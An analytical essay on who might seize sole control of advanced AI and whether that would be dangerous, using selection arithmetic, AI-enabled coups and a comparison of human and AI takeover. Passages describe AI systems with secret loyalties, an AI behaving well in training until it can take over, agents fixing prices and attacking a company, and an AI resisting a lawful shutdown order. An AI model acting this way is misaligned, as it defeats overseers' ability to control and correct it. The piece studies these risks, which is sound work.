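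The evidence on selection suggests an argument that this would be dangerous:

1. Anyone who gains sole control of the most capable AI has passed through a filter for ambition and risk-taking.
2. Those traits persist once the person is in control.
3. Sole control makes one person's choice about risk binding on everyone.
4. No institution can correct that choice.

The four statements show that a sole controller could do great harm, but not that several controllers would do less. The argument needs that comparison to conclude that concentrated control makes a takeoff more dangerous.

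### Who would seize power

A person could gain sole control lawfully, by leading the right company or government when the takeoff begins. Evidence on ordinary politicians and executives suggests that such a person would be more ambitious than most people and probably more willing to take risks, perhaps by half a standard deviation, but it gives little reason to expect recklessness.

Someone who seized control would be different, because most people in a position to seize it would never try. Suppose that 10,000 people could try to seize power with AI, and that 5 per cent of them are callous. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the callous people try, compared with 2 per cent of the others, and that 20 per cent of the callous people who try succeed, compared with 10 per cent of the others who try.

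| | Callous | Others | Callous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Those who try | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| Those who succeed | 10 | 19 | 34% |

Statisticians call this conditioning, which here means estimating what a candidate is like given that he has seized power, rather than what a typical candidate is like. A rare trait can become common after two moderate filters, though about two-thirds of the successful usurpers in this example are still not callous.

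Selection also applies to traits that look better than ambition or recklessness. Someone who is certain that only she can prevent a catastrophe may be much more likely to try to seize power than someone with doubts. Successful usurpers could therefore include many sincere people who overrate their own judgement.

Nobody has measured either ratio. The first depends mostly on character, while the second depends on what it takes to seize power, which AI could change.

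### How AI could replace cooperating people

Taking over a country has always required the help of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and engineers can resign. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this restraint by doing those people's work. It describes three ways this could happen, and each would probably favour a different kind of person.

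A leader could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. This would favour presidents, generals and chief executives. Those who did it would have been selected first by the ordinary process for reaching high office, and then by their willingness to abuse it.

People who build AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which the systems would keep when armies and ministries later adopted them. The plotters might have to hide the plan for years. An impulsive person would probably give it away, so this method favours patient and manipulative people.

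A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, planning or designing weapons. This favours whoever is ahead when the takeoff begins. If the models of contests are right, those people will often have taken large risks to get the lead.

Removing the need for allies could also help callous people. In Anderson's studies of former students, disagreeable people gained power by intimidating others but lost about as much by being ungenerous. Suppose that callous would-be usurpers in the example were half as likely to succeed as others because fewer people would follow them. They would then make up 12 per cent of successful usurpers. If AI made followers unnecessary and everyone had the same chance of success, their share would rise to 21 per cent.

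Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, quotes his remark that they must worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". If ten people seize power together, six of them could push out the other four, and four of the six could push out the remaining two. Anyone who foresees this may prefer not to start, but a person who needs only obedient machines to seize power does not have this worry.

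The AI systems would have to be obedient, however. In a reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it easy for AI systems to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily have people monitor it at the same time. This risk might deter careful people but not reckless ones, which would further select for recklessness among those who try.

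### Whether sole control would make a bold person careful

The evidence on whether boldness lasts is mixed. People in the German household panel became more cautious after they became leaders, but national leaders with a more secure hold on office were more likely to start a crisis. None of these people had anything like sole control of advanced AI, which would change a person's circumstances much more than a promotion does.

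Concentrating control removes rivals, so a sole controller can wait. In the model of the race to build AI, teams cut safety only to beat one another, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. This is the best objection to the argument, because haste is one of the main dangers of a takeoff, and even a bold person has no reason to hurry if they lose nothing by waiting.

But a controller may lose something by waiting. Suppose he is 80 and has a 50 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years unless a more capable AI cures ageing. Building that AI now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would reduce that to 1 per cent. If he cares only about his own survival, he should build it now, which gives him a 90 per cent chance of living instead of just under 50 per cent. A 20-year-old with a 1 per cent chance of dying in that time would do better to wait.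 The 80-year-old's choice would be reckless even if he had no special liking for risk.

The chance to slow down also comes only after someone has won. Before that, the prospect of sole control makes the race more dangerous. The winner stands to gain more, and everyone else may lose any say in the future, so each team has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety.

Bostrom gave several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. They may not want much more than they have, or they may follow moral rules even when breaking them would benefit them. They may also be unsure of winning, unable to agree among themselves, or deterred by what they would lose. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after the Second World War and did not try to conquer the world. One explanation is that a nuclear war would have done too much moral, economic, political and human harm.

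Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* adds that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that many such restraints would not apply to an AI system. Selection could weaken these restraints in human controllers too. If nine people in ten would refuse the gamble, but most of those who try for sole control come from the remaining tenth, we can infer little about the controller from the average person's caution. The American example is also weak evidence about character, because a president who wanted to conquer the world would have needed Congress, the armed forces and the voters to go along.

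AI could also give a controller better advice than any ruler has ever had. Good advice could correct overconfidence. But a bold controller who knows that a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster may still go ahead, and one who doesn't care about other people may accept much worse odds.

The controller also has to listen to advice. In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives spend too little on information. A controller who can choose among several AI advisers, or retrain the one he has, may end up with one that agrees with him. So the controllers who most need good advice are the least likely to get it.

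### Whether anyone could overrule the controller

Early in a takeoff, a person with sole control of AI would not yet control everything else. Other people would still run the power stations, chip factories and data centres, and a government could cut off a company's electricity. One person's decisions would bind everyone only once AI could defeat or replace these people, or once a single decision could cause a disaster before they reacted. The claim that sole control lets one person decide for everyone therefore becomes more accurate as the takeoff goes on.

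Even a controller who took no risks would have a great deal of power over other people. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone, even if nobody ever exercises it. Bales contrasts this with a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. A kind and careful sole controller whom nobody had chosen would still dominate everyone else in this sense, because their safety would depend on the controller staying that way.

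Institutions have sometimes restrained bold leaders, including some revolutionaries, but such restraint depends on people's cooperation. For example, a party committee can remove a leader only if soldiers and officials obey it afterwards.

In 2023 OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to leave. If AI systems had been doing most of the company's research, the threat would have mattered much less, and the outcome might have depended on whose instructions the systems followed. AI could therefore make a board more powerful than it was in 2023, or irrelevant. An institution's ability to correct a sole controller depends on who can change the AI systems' instructions, which companies and governments can still decide before a takeoff.

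### Human takeover and AI takeover

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person using AI to seize control with AI systems seizing control for themselves. He calls the piece a rough research note and leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad.

He expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Selfishness and cruelty often gave people an evolutionary advantage, and people can still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can reward an AI for good behaviour throughout its training and monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

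Davidson then supposes that a takeover has happened, which makes both the human and the AI look worse. A person who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and high in dark traits. If an AI seized power, attempts to keep it under human control must have failed.

Learning that an AI has seized power could lower our estimate of its values more than learning the same about a person, because we know less about what the AI's values would be. Suppose we could score values, with higher scores being better, and people had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Our best guess for AI is an average of 1, but we are so uncertain that the standard deviation is 3. If anyone scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average −2.4 and the AI systems that did so would average −3.6, even though AI has the higher average overall.

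Davidson doubts that a single cut-off like this is the right model. Whether an agent seizes power depends largely on its willingness to respect laws and accept correction, and only partly on its aims. Developers might fail to make an AI accept human control but still give it fairly good aims. In that case, a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

He also thinks people are more likely to do harm out of sadism or revenge and to make disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats. But he points out that a person who followed AI advice could avoid the same mistakes. He adds that people with dark traits often treat others badly to gain something. A ruler who already had everything would have less reason to do so, although this would not restrain someone who enjoyed cruelty.

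His most serious doubt is about future training. If developers train AI mostly on automated tasks with automated rewards, they may produce systems that are productive and ambitious rather than kind. Such systems might use the future for something people would find worthless.

The discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong was mostly about how hard it is to give AI good aims. Several commenters thought Davidson would be right if this were easy and wrong if it were hard. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its aims, because good behaviour would earn it rewards until it had the chance to take over. Developers could therefore learn very little from its behaviour in training about what it would do afterwards.

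Another objection was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. A critic replied that no ruler has ever been able to do without other people. Conquerors spared some groups because they needed soldiers, workers and allies, and a ruler who could replace all of them with machines might spare no one. The first commenter answered that most of what people want, including love, obedience and admiration, has to come from other people. The critic expected AI companions to satisfy those wants too, though neither could offer direct evidence.

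Some commenters thought people would be more likely to recover from human rule than from rule by an AI. A dictator can die or change his mind, and may have children who want things to go well for everyone. But a dictator with very capable AI would ask it how to stay in power, and might use it to avoid ageing. One commenter doubted that a dictator who joined his mind to an AI would remain the same person, and couldn't say whether the result would be good, bad or merely strange.

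Conditioning probably counts heavily against the human when the model is stolen. A company might decide that its model is too dangerous to use for AI research, but fail to protect the file that contains it. Control would then go to someone able and willing to break into a large company or a government. One commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover, and concluded that companies should guard their models better.

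Davidson's claim about the good character of AI systems was easier to accept in January 2025 than it is now. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a fuller copy of the discussion, a commenter cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. People cooperated 37 per cent of the time, but the commenter points out that the model had nothing to lose. Since then, agents in simulated businesses have fixed prices and broken agreements, and a swarm of agents has attacked a real company. Davidson's worry about automated rewards now looks at least as important as his reasons for optimism.

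The comparison is too uncertain to settle which takeover would be worse, but it does count against the assumption that a takeover is tolerable as long as a human is in charge. Under Bales's definition, humanity as a whole keeps its influence over civilisation even if every decision depends on the whims of one dictator, although for the other eight billion people this would differ little from a takeover by AI.

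One could still argue that a human takeover would be the lesser evil if it ended the race and so prevented an AI takeover. Suppose that AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, human takeover would destroy a tenth of it, and there is a 20 per cent chance of AI takeover without a coup. The expected loss is then 20 per cent without a coup, and 10 per cent with a coup that removes the danger from AI completely. But if the plotter's dependence on AI left a 15 per cent chance that the AI took over anyway, the expected loss would be 23.5 per cent. The coup would reduce the expected loss only if it cut the chance of AI takeover to below about 11 per cent.

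A successful coup would also weaken the case for staging it. If an AI that could seize a country handed power to the person who gave the order, that would show that people can control such systems, as a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes. The AI takeover that the coup was meant to prevent would then have been less likely than it had seemed.

### One controller or several

Spreading control over AI can mean that several people can each act alone, or that several people must agree before anyone acts. These have opposite effects on risk. The next table gives the chance that a reckless project goes ahead if only reckless controllers would support it, assuming each controller's character is independent of the others'.

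| Arrangement | If 20% of controllers are reckless | If 50% are reckless |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 20% | 50% |
| Five, each able to act alone | 67% | 97% |
| Five, majority vote | 6% | 50% |
| Five, all must agree | 0.03% | 3% |

If five controllers can each act alone, the most reckless of them decides for everyone. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, caused by differences in character instead of errors of judgement. Simply giving more companies the most capable AI, as some critics of concentrated control want, may therefore make a disaster more likely.

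Letting many people act alone also makes misuse more likely, for the reason Persson and Savulescu gave about cognitive enhancement. A sole controller could withhold dangerous abilities from everyone else, but nobody could deny the controller access to them.

Requiring agreement makes reckless projects much less likely, but it also blocks good ones. If each of five careful controllers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe and valuable project, all five will approve it only 33 per cent of the time. In an emergency, such as an attack by someone else's AI, the delay in reaching agreement could be dangerous.

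The last column shows how selection weakens shared control. A majority vote protects well when few controllers are reckless, but not at all when half of them are. Controllers who reached their posts through the same contests may also share faults, which would make agreement among them less reassuring than the table suggests. A committee of five company founders would be a weaker check than one that also included judges, scientists and people chosen by lot.

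The four statements therefore support the conclusion that concentrated control makes a takeoff more dangerous only if the realistic alternative is shared control, in which several controllers can stop one another. If the alternative is an unrestrained race, a single controller is safer, and could be safer even if fairly reckless. In the table, one controller who was more likely than not to be reckless would still be safer than five ordinary ones who could each act alone.

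Sole control has another drawback that the table leaves out. If one of several controllers turns out to be cruel or incompetent without causing a general disaster, the others may be able to limit the damage. With a sole controller, nobody could do so, and the harm could continue for as long as that controller stayed in power.

### Safeguards before and during a takeoff

The earliest safeguard is to change who gets the posts from which someone could take control. Companies and governments could ask former subordinates about candidates, screen for dark traits, or draw lots among finalists. The evidence for lotteries is weak, since drawing lots among the top three hardly reduced abuse of power in the Zurich experiment. Nobody has tested whether screening heads of companies or governments prevents abuse.

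Screening would also have a limited effect on the number of attempts to seize power. If it replaced half of the 500 callous candidates in the earlier example with people who were not callous, the callous share of successful usurpers would fall from 34 to 20 per cent. But the number of attempts would fall only from 240 to 220, because most attempts came from the other candidates.

Dividing authority among several controllers works unless all of them are reckless. A company could require three people from different organisations to approve any change to the aims of its most capable AI, and could build this requirement into the computer system so that no one could make the change alone. Legal authority may not be enough by itself. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

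The best evidence for dividing authority comes from revolutionary governments, which got into fewer conflicts when their leaders were constrained. This evidence is about countries, and leaders partly decide how constrained they are, but it is still stronger than the evidence for any method of choosing controllers. Dividing authority can fail if rivals distrust one another. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but Dialogue Review reports that the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

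Someone trying to seize power would again need other people's cooperation if AI systems refused to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build in this refusal, so that the systems obey the law rather than whoever is giving orders. If AI refused nine in ten of the usurpers in the example, successful seizures would fall from 29 to about 3.

There is little evidence that refusal would hold. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have often found ways around it. A usurper who controlled the training could remove the refusal or make an exception for himself. Refusal is therefore more likely to stop a president or general using AI that someone else built than to stop the head of the company that builds it.

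Refusal is also risky, because an AI that decides for itself which orders are legitimate can make mistakes. For example, an AI that runs a data centre might mistake a government's lawful order to shut it down in an emergency for a coup. The independence that lets the AI resist a usurper would then let it resist legitimate control. Developers could reduce this danger by training AI to refuse to help with a seizure of power but not to act on its own to prevent one.

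Outside inspection could catch a usurper who tampers with training. Inspectors could look for secret loyalties in a finished model, check who has access to it, and compare the instructions it receives with the published rules. METR's staff now have employee-level access at Anthropic. But the cheating METR found in an OpenAI model was easy to see, and a loyalty hidden by a skilled engineer would be much harder to find. No inspector has yet shown that they could find one in a leading company's newest model.

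Inspectors would also have to be quick. Anthropic has promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a takeoff lasting a few weeks could begin and end between two reports. An inspector inside the company might notice it in time, but would then need to reach someone outside who still had the power to stop the work.
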